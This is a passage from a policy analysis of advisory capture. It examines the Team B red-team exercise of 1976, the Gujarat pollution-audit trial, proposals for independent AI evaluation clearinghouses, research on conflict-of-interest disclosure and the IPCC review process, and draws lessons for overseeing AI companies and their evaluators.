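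The definitions are also very broad. Lobbying, sponsoring research and complaining about unfair rules all count as mechanisms of capture, whether or not they affect policy. Breaking copyright law also counts, although ignoring a law does not in itself influence the people who make or enforce it. It is therefore not surprising that 64 of the 75 Reuters stories contained at least one mechanism.

Two researchers labelled each story independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 stories, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to produce a final list, but another team using the same definitions might well produce a different one.

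Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the extent of capture or its causes. They say in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot "draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. Yet they present the study on their laboratory's website under a headline about a "significant threat to rule of law". The study does offer terms for describing companies' tactics and a record of the arguments that journalists report. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 stories.

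Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the interview study, and foundations including MacArthur, Luminate and part of the Omidyar Group support the laboratory behind the news study. Some of these foundations may welcome criticism of large technology companies. The funding is a reason to look closely at both studies' methods, but the weaknesses described above would exist regardless of who paid.

Tran and colleagues tested one channel of influence more directly by analysing 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies captured agencies by flooding them with technical material, company comments should have contained unusually large amounts of it. But businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal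 sources. This fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. However, the researchers could not see private meetings, and they measured what companies submitted, not what persuaded officials.

### Warnings, reassurance and who benefits

Critics of AI warnings say alarm serves the foundations that fund safety research, or established companies that can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in a theory of regulatory capture whose standard example is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists want the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. Others say reassurance serves companies in a hurry to sell their models, or governments that have promised growth.

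Pointing out who benefits can't settle either charge, because every conclusion about AI risk suits somebody with money. AI companies and safety charities aren't the only groups that might gain from alarm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens established interests in education, health care, finance, law and the media, which could also try to influence a regulator. Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some, including those made by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has pledged to support candidates who oppose "misguided regulatory policy".

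If warnings mainly served established AI companies, those companies should have been lobbying for strict rules. In 2024 the evidence mostly pointed the other way. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI, and most of the experts they interviewed feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought AI developers weren't trying to do this yet because their products were not a commercial success, which they have since become. A former staffer described a more modest strategy, in which a large company asks the government to require what the company already does, so that only its competitors face new costs. That could explain why a company supports a particular rule, but it doesn't show that the people warning about AI changed their conclusions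 to help the company.

The same document can also contain both a warning and reassurance. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A company might describe a danger in detail and then present its own procedures as the solution.

The before-and-after test has not yet revealed a case of capture on either side of the AI debate. Yoshua Bengio was warning about AI before the British government appointed him. Five of the researchers who wanted strong evidence before far-reaching regulation had undisclosed company ties, but nobody has shown that their views were different before those ties began.

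Comparing advisers with different backers can reveal disagreements that match their interests, but the truth need not lie halfway between them. For example, DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far the V4 model lagged behind American ones. Each estimate suited the organisation that made it, but CAISI had the better evidence.

The errors in the 2022 forecasting tournament count against a simple version of each charge. Specialists underestimated AI progress rather than exaggerating it. Superforecasters underestimated it even more, though most had no obvious stake in AI companies, so someone can be wrongly reassuring without being captured.

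An unwelcome finding deserves extra weight only if it is unwelcome to everyone the adviser depends on. METR agreed with Anthropic that automated research posed a low risk of catastrophe. This may have disappointed donors who fear losing control of AI, but it suited Anthropic, whose models METR can test only with the company's permission, so the full factor of 4 should not apply. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning was unwelcome to the company but may have suited those donors. CAISI's reports that the American lead was shrinking were unwelcome to an administration that had boasted of American dominance, although a closer race with China might also help CAISI win a larger budget.

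Readers can apply the standard-of-proof test to a published report without waiting for new data. Those who demand strong evidence before a government restricts a model should demand equally strong evidence before a company calls it safe. For example, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace junior researchers. Readers can fairly ask whether the company would have accepted a survey that small as proof that the model could. The same question applies to people who warn about AI when they treat one striking test result as a sign of danger but dismiss a reassuring result from an equally small test.

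## Red teams and organised dissent

An advisory body can test its conclusions before publishing them by assigning someone to argue against them. This can reveal that the body has drifted toward the client's view without anyone inside noticing. It can also give the client a second set of advisers who say what the first set would not.

### Ways to organise disagreement

If an AI testing institute is about to report that a new model would not help an amateur make a biological weapon, the director could ask a colleague to act as devil's advocate and argue the opposite, whatever that colleague believes. This takes little effort. Because everyone knows the advocate is playing a role, the advocate risks little, but everyone can also discount the objections.

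A red team builds a rival analysis, with its own staff and time to look for evidence. The director could instead give two competing teams the same evidence and have each write an estimate without seeing the other's. If the estimates differ widely, the client learns that the answer depends heavily on who did the work. People who really disagree could also design a study together and agree in advance which results would change their minds.

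Joint work of this kind can succeed without bringing the two sides closer. Suppose a worried analyst puts the chance of high risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. They agree on a test that a model is four times as likely to fail if the risk is high as if it is low. If the model fails, the worried analyst should move to 50% and the sceptic to about 4%. Both give the result the same weight, but the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 46. A client who judged the exercise by whether opinions converged would call it a failure, even though the analysts agree on what the evidence means.

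### How Team B came about

The best-documented red team in government is Team B, which challenged official American estimates of Soviet nuclear forces in 1976. Its sponsors could cite a real failure in earlier estimates. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a historical chapter by Raymond Garthoff, recounts that in 1964 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 long-range missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371 launchers by then. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and they repeated the mistake for several years.

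Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, publicised these errors in 1974. He examined 51 forecast ranges published by defence secretaries. Rovner reports that the low end of the range never exceeded the actual figure, and the high end did so only nine times. The errors clearly leaned towards underestimation, although many came from the same mistaken assumption. Between 1959 and 1961, the agencies had made the opposite error and greatly overestimated Soviet missile numbers.

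The complaint reached the president through his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work. The board already thought the estimates too optimistic when its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford in August 1975 to order a "competitive analysis". CIA director William Colby objected that an improvised group could hardly produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies did, and Ford put the idea off.

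The CIA then had three current and former officers review its record. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, quotes the board's executive secretary, who found their study so "condemnatory" that nobody could argue against doing something. Rovner, however, describes the study as generally favourable to the agencies, apart from their failure to foresee the missile buildup.

The board asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was struggling to hold off Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. Reagan accused Ford of weakness toward Moscow. George Carver, now one of Bush's deputies, warned that some board members wanted intelligence officers to stress the worst the Soviets could do, so that the government would respond. Bush approved the exercise on 26 May. Rovner sees the approval as a gesture to the party's right, which fits his theory that leaders politicize intelligence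 when they need support at home, but he concedes that Bush's reasons are unclear.

### Choosing the members

There were three B Teams. Two studied technical questions, Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third studied Soviet objectives, and it is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its nine other members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

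Team B's own report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly states that the organisers deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The next sentence assures readers that the team tried to be objective. National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), a set of excerpts with an admiring introduction, includes that assurance but omits the sentence about selection.

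Accounts differ on who chose the members. Pipes insists that the CIA, not the board, searched for them. Bush appointed him leader after two other candidates fell through. Pipes took two people from a list the CIA gave him and proposed the rest himself, and the CIA turned down two of his suggestions. But *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, found that board members took an active part in selecting the teams. According to Rovner, Bush had also assured the board's chairman that the membership would closely follow the board's suggestions. So the CIA made the appointments, but people who wanted a different answer had a large say in them.

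Pipes asked the officials who briefed him whether the team should judge between rival views or argue for an alternative one. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. That is a reasonable instruction for a red team, as long as readers of the result know about it.

### What Team B concluded

Team B's central charge was "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. American strategists generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. Team B argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, and that they wanted superiority over the United States. It thought they might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to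 1983.

Team B's report also accused the official estimators of something very close to audience capture. It claimed that they sometimes played down the Soviet buildup because of its implications for arms talks with Moscow. The report did not allege that anyone had ordered this, and said the slant seemed to come mainly from a "strong and understandable awareness" of the policies at stake.

Team B's best example concerned missile defence. In 1967 the estimators wrote that cost would force Soviet leaders to make difficult choices about building more defences. They played this argument down in 1968 and had dropped it by 1971. Team B found no new evidence to explain the change, and noted that it followed shifts in American policy on missile defence and arms control. It called this "a strong circumstantial case" for political influence. The case is suggestive, but the arms talks were also changing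 what the Soviet Union was likely to build, and Team B did not compare the official estimates with those of forecasters who had no stake in the talks.

### The confrontation and the leak

The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The CIA sent junior analysts to argue with generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalls that one question left the CIA's first speaker open-mouthed and unable to reply. In an interview that Rovner quotes, Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, remembered Pipes's presentation as nonsense that "sounded good". When Pipes finished, someone on his side jumped up and said it was what they had been waiting to hear. Neither Pipes nor Lehman describes evidence changing anyone's mind.

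Team B's effect on the official estimate is still disputed. Pipes thought the CIA's final version agreed with his team on every essential point, and Rovner also believes Team B strongly influenced it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected a press claim that the estimate had turned 180 degrees, while Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small and attributes some of the changes to new evidence. The estimate's text suggests a limited change. In December 1976 the CIA wrote that Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them more freedom to act abroad. The armed services had argued roughly the same thing in dissent two years earlier, and Team B's view went much further. By 1980 the CIA was again describing the United States and the Soviet Union as about equal.

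The exercise was supposed to be secret. The Boston Globe reported it on 20 October 1976, while the team was still writing, and The New York Times put it on the front page on 26 December. Jimmy Carter was about to take office and had promised to pursue an arms treaty and cut the defence budget by $5 billion. The timing made Team B look like an attempt to constrain him, though the board had proposed the exercise long before he was elected. Pipes gave the Times reporter a short interview after learning that Bush and Lehman had already spoken to him. The Senate committee could not establish who had first leaked the story.

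### Team B's claims and later evidence

Several of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. The right-hand column is based on Garthoff's account, which was published by the agency that Team B had attacked.

| What Team B expected or feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| Continued progress on the mobile SS-16 missile, and conversion of shorter-range SS-20s to reach America | The Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
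| No restraint on nuclear forces from the needs of the civilian economy | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |
| New ways of finding submarines without using sound, possibly already in service | The threat did not arise |
| Soviet superiority within ten years, and a more aggressive foreign policy | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

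Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that its corrections to specific points in the official estimates always made the threat look larger. Some of these errors share a cause, since a team that overestimates Soviet ambition will overestimate both bombers and missiles. Even so, Team B's errors were at least as clearly one-sided as those it was appointed to correct.

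The submarine claim shows how Team B's standard of proof shifted. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, but American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The spending was a reason to take that possibility seriously, but the lack of any sighting was a reason to doubt it. If there were a 20% chance that such a system existed, and American intelligence would miss an existing system 30% of the time, then a search that found nothing should lower the chance to about 7%. The chance could rise only if searchers were more likely to find nothing when the system existed than when it did not. Team B did also call for a neutral scientific review, and said that nobody could forecast Soviet success with confidence until one had taken place.

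A different B Team examined Soviet missile accuracy. It was one of the technical groups whose discussions the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised as constructive. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, later checked the American estimates against Soviet archives. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads land, so a smaller radius means a more dangerous missile. Before the exercise, American agencies put that radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles able to send several warheads to separate targets. After the B Team challenged them, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres, but the figure in the Soviet archives is 650 to 700 metres.

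So the official figure was already too alarming, and the red team helped move it further from the truth. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning for nuclear war. Suppose, for example, that a warhead must land within 300 metres of a missile silo to destroy it, that misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, and that the attacker aims two warheads at each silo.

| Assumed accuracy | Share of silos destroyed |
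|---|---|
| 700 metres (Soviet archives) | 22% |
| 470 metres (estimate before the B Team) | 43% |
| 400 metres (estimate after it) | 54% |

In the late 1970s, the American defence debate centred on fears that a Soviet first strike could wipe out the country's land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

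Later evidence gives Team B more support on how the Soviet military thought. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1995 study, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, which found that Soviet leaders supported preparations for fighting a nuclear war. Team B was right to take such preparations seriously, but it left out that the same leaders recognised the war would be a catastrophe. Podvig adds that the Soviet leadership chose its missile programme of the 1970s after a long internal argument, with the aim of having missiles that could survive an attack and strike back.

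### A red team with an audience

Team B's conclusions resulted from a selection effect, and probably not from audience capture in the strict sense. The Senate committee decided that the team's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. Team B's members had held their views for years, several had published them, and nothing suggests that they changed their conclusions to please the board.

For the board, though, the effect was much the same as if it had captured an adviser. It believed the estimates were too optimistic and helped pick people who agreed, and those people reported the same conclusion. When Pipes presented the findings in December, the board asked only a few perfunctory questions. He later heard that many members had been "thunderstruck" by what they saw as the first realistic account of Soviet intentions. They had learned very little from the verdict itself, because they had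 helped choose people who were likely to reach it. The useful part of such a report is the specific mistakes it identifies, which others can check.

The exercise also did not give readers comparable estimates, which are what make competing teams informative. The official estimators were writing a broad survey of Soviet forces. Team B was supposed to produce alternative estimates on some of the same questions, but it spent much of its effort criticising estimates from earlier years and refused when the CIA asked it to stop. Pipes had a fair reason for this. If the CIA's methods were faulty, correcting one estimate would do little good, because the next would be wrong again. But as a result, the two documents were about different things.

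Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues on the committee and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official process already allowed dissent. The Defense Department had more people on the official side in 1976 than the CIA did, and any agency could record its disagreement in the text.

### The defenders' case

Two other senators on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan was not surprised by its one-sided membership, because its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He argued that if the government had run a similar experiment in 1962, it would have been right to pick people who had doubted the earlier exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile numbers. He also predicted that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel biased.

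Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two reports but refused to ask which was correct. He wrote that dissenters inside the agencies had for years been confined to "little footnotes", which policymakers could easily ignore. Pipes similarly complained that he had found no newspaper that asked whether the assessment of Soviet intentions was right. He compared this to asking whether a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness dislikes the family, instead of whether the diagnosis is correct.

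Pipes and Wallop are right that motives don't settle whether a claim is true. But in 1977 nobody outside government could read Team B's evidence, so how its members were chosen was one of the few things the public could judge it by. Accuracy is the better test, and now that outsiders can check Team B's specific claims, most have proved wrong.

Moynihan's argument is harder to answer. A panel that represents every opinion may produce an inoffensive compromise, which is what he and Wallop disliked about the official estimates. A one-sided red team can be more useful, as long as nobody treats its findings as impartial. The 1976 exercise was weak because the government appointed a team on only one side. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C" instead of a hard-line Team B. Such a team might have asked whether the Soviet economy could support the army for much longer.

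The National Institute for Public Policy credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and thinks that mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary is just like oneself, still distorts American assessments. Analysts should ask what the other side believes, so the warning is sound even though Team B's forecasts were wrong. But a team can avoid mirror-imaging and still misjudge its adversary, as Team B did.

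### When a red team is useful

Governments could easily repeat the 1976 exercise with AI. A minister who has promised light regulation could appoint known optimists to attack a testing institute's warnings, then describe the result as independent scrutiny. A minister who wants a larger department could do the same with known pessimists when the institute's findings are reassuring. Four conditions would make it harder to misuse a red team this way.

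**Someone other than the interested client chooses the members.** Formal control over appointments isn't enough, since the CIA had it in 1976 and still followed the board's wishes. The Senate committee recommended panels that were "broadly representative". If that would produce only a bland compromise, a government could appoint two red teams, one to argue that the risk is higher than the official estimate and one to argue that it is lower. If only one finds serious mistakes, the client learns something neither team could have shown alone. The report should explain how the members were chosen, as Team B's did, and later editions should keep the explanation.

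**A red team needs the same evidence as the institute it is checking, and enough time to use it.** Team B could see the data behind the official estimate, which is more than most outside critics of an AI company get. But it had only twelve weeks, some members had less, and it acknowledged in its report that the work had flaws as a result. It also made no attempt to weigh Soviet forces against American ones, though the danger depended on the comparison. Red teams examining a claim about an AI model would need the model, the test records and the results that the institute left out of its report. They should also answer the same question as the institute, in terms that later events can confirm or refute. Team B's forecast of 500 bombers by 1984 was at least one that people could check.

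**The red team should be free to publish its findings, or the institute should have to answer them.** Without such a requirement, a client can listen politely to a dissenter and change nothing. Secrecy hurt both Team B and its opponents. The report was still classified ten years later, so the public debate relied on leaks that the Senate committee called garbled and one-sided. After the first leaks, Pipes suggested a short official statement, but his superiors refused. When a finding is too dangerous to publish, the institute could reply in writing to each criticism, saying whether it accepts the point and why, and a legislative committee with the right clearances could read both the findings and the reply.

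Dissenters need protection from retaliation. The outsiders on Team B risked little by attacking the CIA, because they did not depend on it for a career. An employee who attacks the institute's own report risks more, and the dismissals that followed the Venezuela assessment show that people who stand by an unwelcome finding can lose their jobs. At a minimum, the manager whose work a dissenter criticises should not decide that person's next post. The official analysts need protection too, because a client may assume that whoever loses the debate is wrong. The Senate committee faulted the agencies for sending junior staff to face Team B's celebrated members.

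Rewards can bias a red team as much as punishments. Pipes joined the staff of Reagan's National Security Council in 1981, when Team B's view of the Soviet Union had become much closer to official policy. There is no evidence that he was hoping for such a post in 1976, and his opinions were well known long before then. But a critic of the present government who hopes to work for the next one also has an audience to please.

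## Changing who pays, who assigns and who reviews

A red team challenges an adviser's conclusions after the adviser has reached them. Other safeguards work earlier, by changing what the adviser stands to gain or lose from a particular answer. The best evidence that this can work comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a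 proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably reported readings they hadn't taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly put about half the plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
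2. A central pool of money, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

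The researchers also sent the colleges to plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a reading far below it would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of 80%.

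About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system had cut their pollution to 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

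Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, where they had less to gain from pleasing the plant, so the improvement did not come merely from bringing in more honest auditors.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, but they expect the parts to depend on each other, so a government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost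 of taking them.

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since auditors know when they are recording readings that nobody took. That makes it closer to fraud than to audience capture. The reform may also reduce sincere drift, although the Gujarat trial did not test this. Forensic experts in the American experiment leaned toward whichever side they thought had hired them, and an adviser paid from a common pool has no side to favor.

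### What carries over to AI

The repeat checks worked because the colleges could put the same instrument in the same pipe. Some findings about AI models can also be checked by repeating the measurement. If an evaluator reports how often a model takes over a simulated network, a second laboratory can run the attack again, as long as the company keeps that version of the model and lets the laboratory use it.

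Many of the judgements that matter most to ministers can't be checked by taking a second measurement. One example is an evaluator's judgement that automated research poses a low risk of catastrophe. A second evaluator could read the same evidence and disagree, but that wouldn't show which of them was right. Paying both for agreeing would bring back the yes-man problem.

Occasional checks are also a weaker deterrent for AI evaluations because there are so few of them. Suppose an auditor files 15 reports a year, the most that one Gujarat team was allowed, and falsifies four. If each report has a 20% chance of a repeat check, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the false reports gets checked. For an AI evaluator that files three reports a year and slants one, the chance is only 20%. An AI scheme would need to recheck most reports, and the small number would make that feasible.

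Finally, academics with no stake in the results assigned the auditors in Gujarat, using money they had raised for a study that ended after two years. A permanent scheme needs a permanent body to assign auditors, and companies, officials and auditors would all have reasons to influence it.

### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed such a body, an "Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse" that Congress would create. It would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, help pay for their work with fees from AI companies, and assign auditors so that companies could not pick their own. It would also oversee the auditing firms, under direct government supervision.

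Interest in outside auditors was already growing. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported in August that state and federal lawmakers were proposing outside auditors for advanced AI models. A draft House bill from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on independent verification. The clearinghouse stands out because it would take the choice of auditor away from the company, as the Gujarat trial did.

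**Funding.** Pooling the fees would help small evaluators most. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many of them risk depending directly on the companies they assess. With a common pool, no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company. The pool would still depend on the companies as a group, especially if the fees were opt-in, as the Federation of American Scientists wants. If six companies paid equal fees, the clearinghouse's staff would know before an audit began that a harsh result could lead the company to leave, which would cut fee income by a sixth.

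Voluntary membership also lets companies stay away if they expect a bad result. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and a plant that filed none risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. An opt-in scheme would probably have lower participation. A fee set by law, which companies owe whether or not they like the results, would solve both problems, but it would give them more reason to lobby the legislators who set it.

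Whoever writes the accreditation standards for auditors can exclude people without discussing their conclusions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some third-party evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work. An accreditor who distrusts that movement could disqualify evaluators with such ties, while one who shares its fears could require technical experience that few ordinary auditing firms have. Either could honestly describe the rule as a quality standard, but both rules would bias the findings by changing who can conduct audits.

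Established auditing firms have their own interest in the rules. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. She also points out that a firm that helped design a company's safety controls should not be trusted without question to assess them. The advice is sensible, and much of it would also favour firms like hers. She acknowledges that assurance must not become too expensive for smaller developers.

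**Assignment.** Choosing evaluators at random leaves little room to influence the choice, but different AI evaluations need different skills, and few organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons. If clearinghouse staff matched evaluators to models by judgement, they could assign the most lenient evaluator to the most powerful company. Drawing at random from all evaluators qualified for a particular test would limit this. But if only two qualify, the company can guess that it will get one of them and start trying to win favour with both.

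**Government control.** The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and expects more partisan influence over them. It gives this as a reason to have private auditors do the testing under an agency's oversight. But an administration that can influence an agency can also influence a clearinghouse under government supervision, either through the choice of director or the budget, as with CAISSI, or by rewriting the accreditation rules.

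The nearest American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The board decides who may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own. The board's history suggests that a clearinghouse could lose its independence through political intervention or through ties to the firms it oversees. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move the board's work into the Securities and Exchange Commission, despite the "grave concern" of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Congress left the provision out of the final law. In 2019 the commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, in part because its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. One of the people who leaked them was a board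 employee hoping for a job at the firm.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a rival design in which the industry's own regulatory organisation uses accredited evaluators and a federal agency supervises the system. The organisation could order a company to fix a model's safeguards or recommend that the model lose its certificate. Industry experts would know where to look for problems, but the industry would also have more say over what counts as a problem.

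American companies have agreed to something much weaker than either design. On 29 September, the day after the clearinghouse proposal appeared, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Under the accord, each company should have an outside auditor or evaluator assess its safety controls and report to an independent committee of its board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Desai complains that it doesn't define who may do the audits, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. If each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement will be close to Gujarat's old system, but without the certificates or the threat of closure.

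### When disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimate was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser had a conflict, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

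| Adviser's reward | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| For a high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates still went up. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, while others may have felt free to push their own interest once the estimator had been warned.

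If a minister learns that a funder prefers a certain answer, a discount based on how such advisers behaved while their ties were secret may therefore be too small, because advisers may slant their advice more once they know the minister is aware of those ties. The jar experiment is an imperfect guide to professional advice, though, because its advisers had no reputation to protect and would not meet the estimator again.

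In later experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. So an official who reads about a think tank's funders in a public register, and decides after the meeting, is freer to reject its advice than one who hears about them from the adviser in person.

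Disclosure also works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, and gave better advice as a result. On this evidence, a disclosure rule might lead an evaluator's staff to sell their shares in AI companies. It would do much less about an evaluator's need for access to unreleased models, because the evaluator can't do its work without that access. METR's statement that OpenAI could block some of its conclusions gave readers reason to be careful, but didn't remove OpenAI's power to block them.

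### Reviewers the writers must answer

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shows how a scientific panel can open its drafts to outside criticism. In 2007 it reported, without a sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the error became a scandal, the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process had worked well overall, but that the authors had not adequately addressed reviewers' doubts about the glacier claim. It also found that the panel had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors, and recommended adopting one.

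The panel adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. The policy covers office holders, authors and the review editors, who check that authors deal with criticism properly. They must declare interests that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict if the holder gains nothing from it, and the panel is supposed to manage such opinions by choosing authors with a range of views. This distinction would be useful in AI, where critics often treat a scientist's long-held fear or confidence like a financial stake.

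Experts review each of the panel's main reports, and then experts and governments review it again. The authors must respond to the comments, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is finished. Outsiders can use this record to check whether the authors demanded more evidence from reviewers who thought a risk was overstated than from those who thought it was understated. They can seldom do this with a think tank or an official tester, whose rejected drafts stay private. Nobody has run a controlled test of whether published replies make a report more accurate. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments, and with that many, authors may be tempted to answer some of them perfunctorily.

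Governments have much more power over the summary for policymakers that accompanies each report. Their delegates approve it line by line and by consensus, with the authors in the room to keep it consistent with the chapters. This makes it hard for a government to disown findings it has approved, but it also lets delegates remove what they dislike. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, along with most of the summary's text on international cooperation. The material stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly.

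The International AI Safety Report gives governments less control. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated representatives to an advisory panel, which can comment on drafts but can't change them, because the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. The report also avoids recommending policies, so governments have less reason to fight over its wording.

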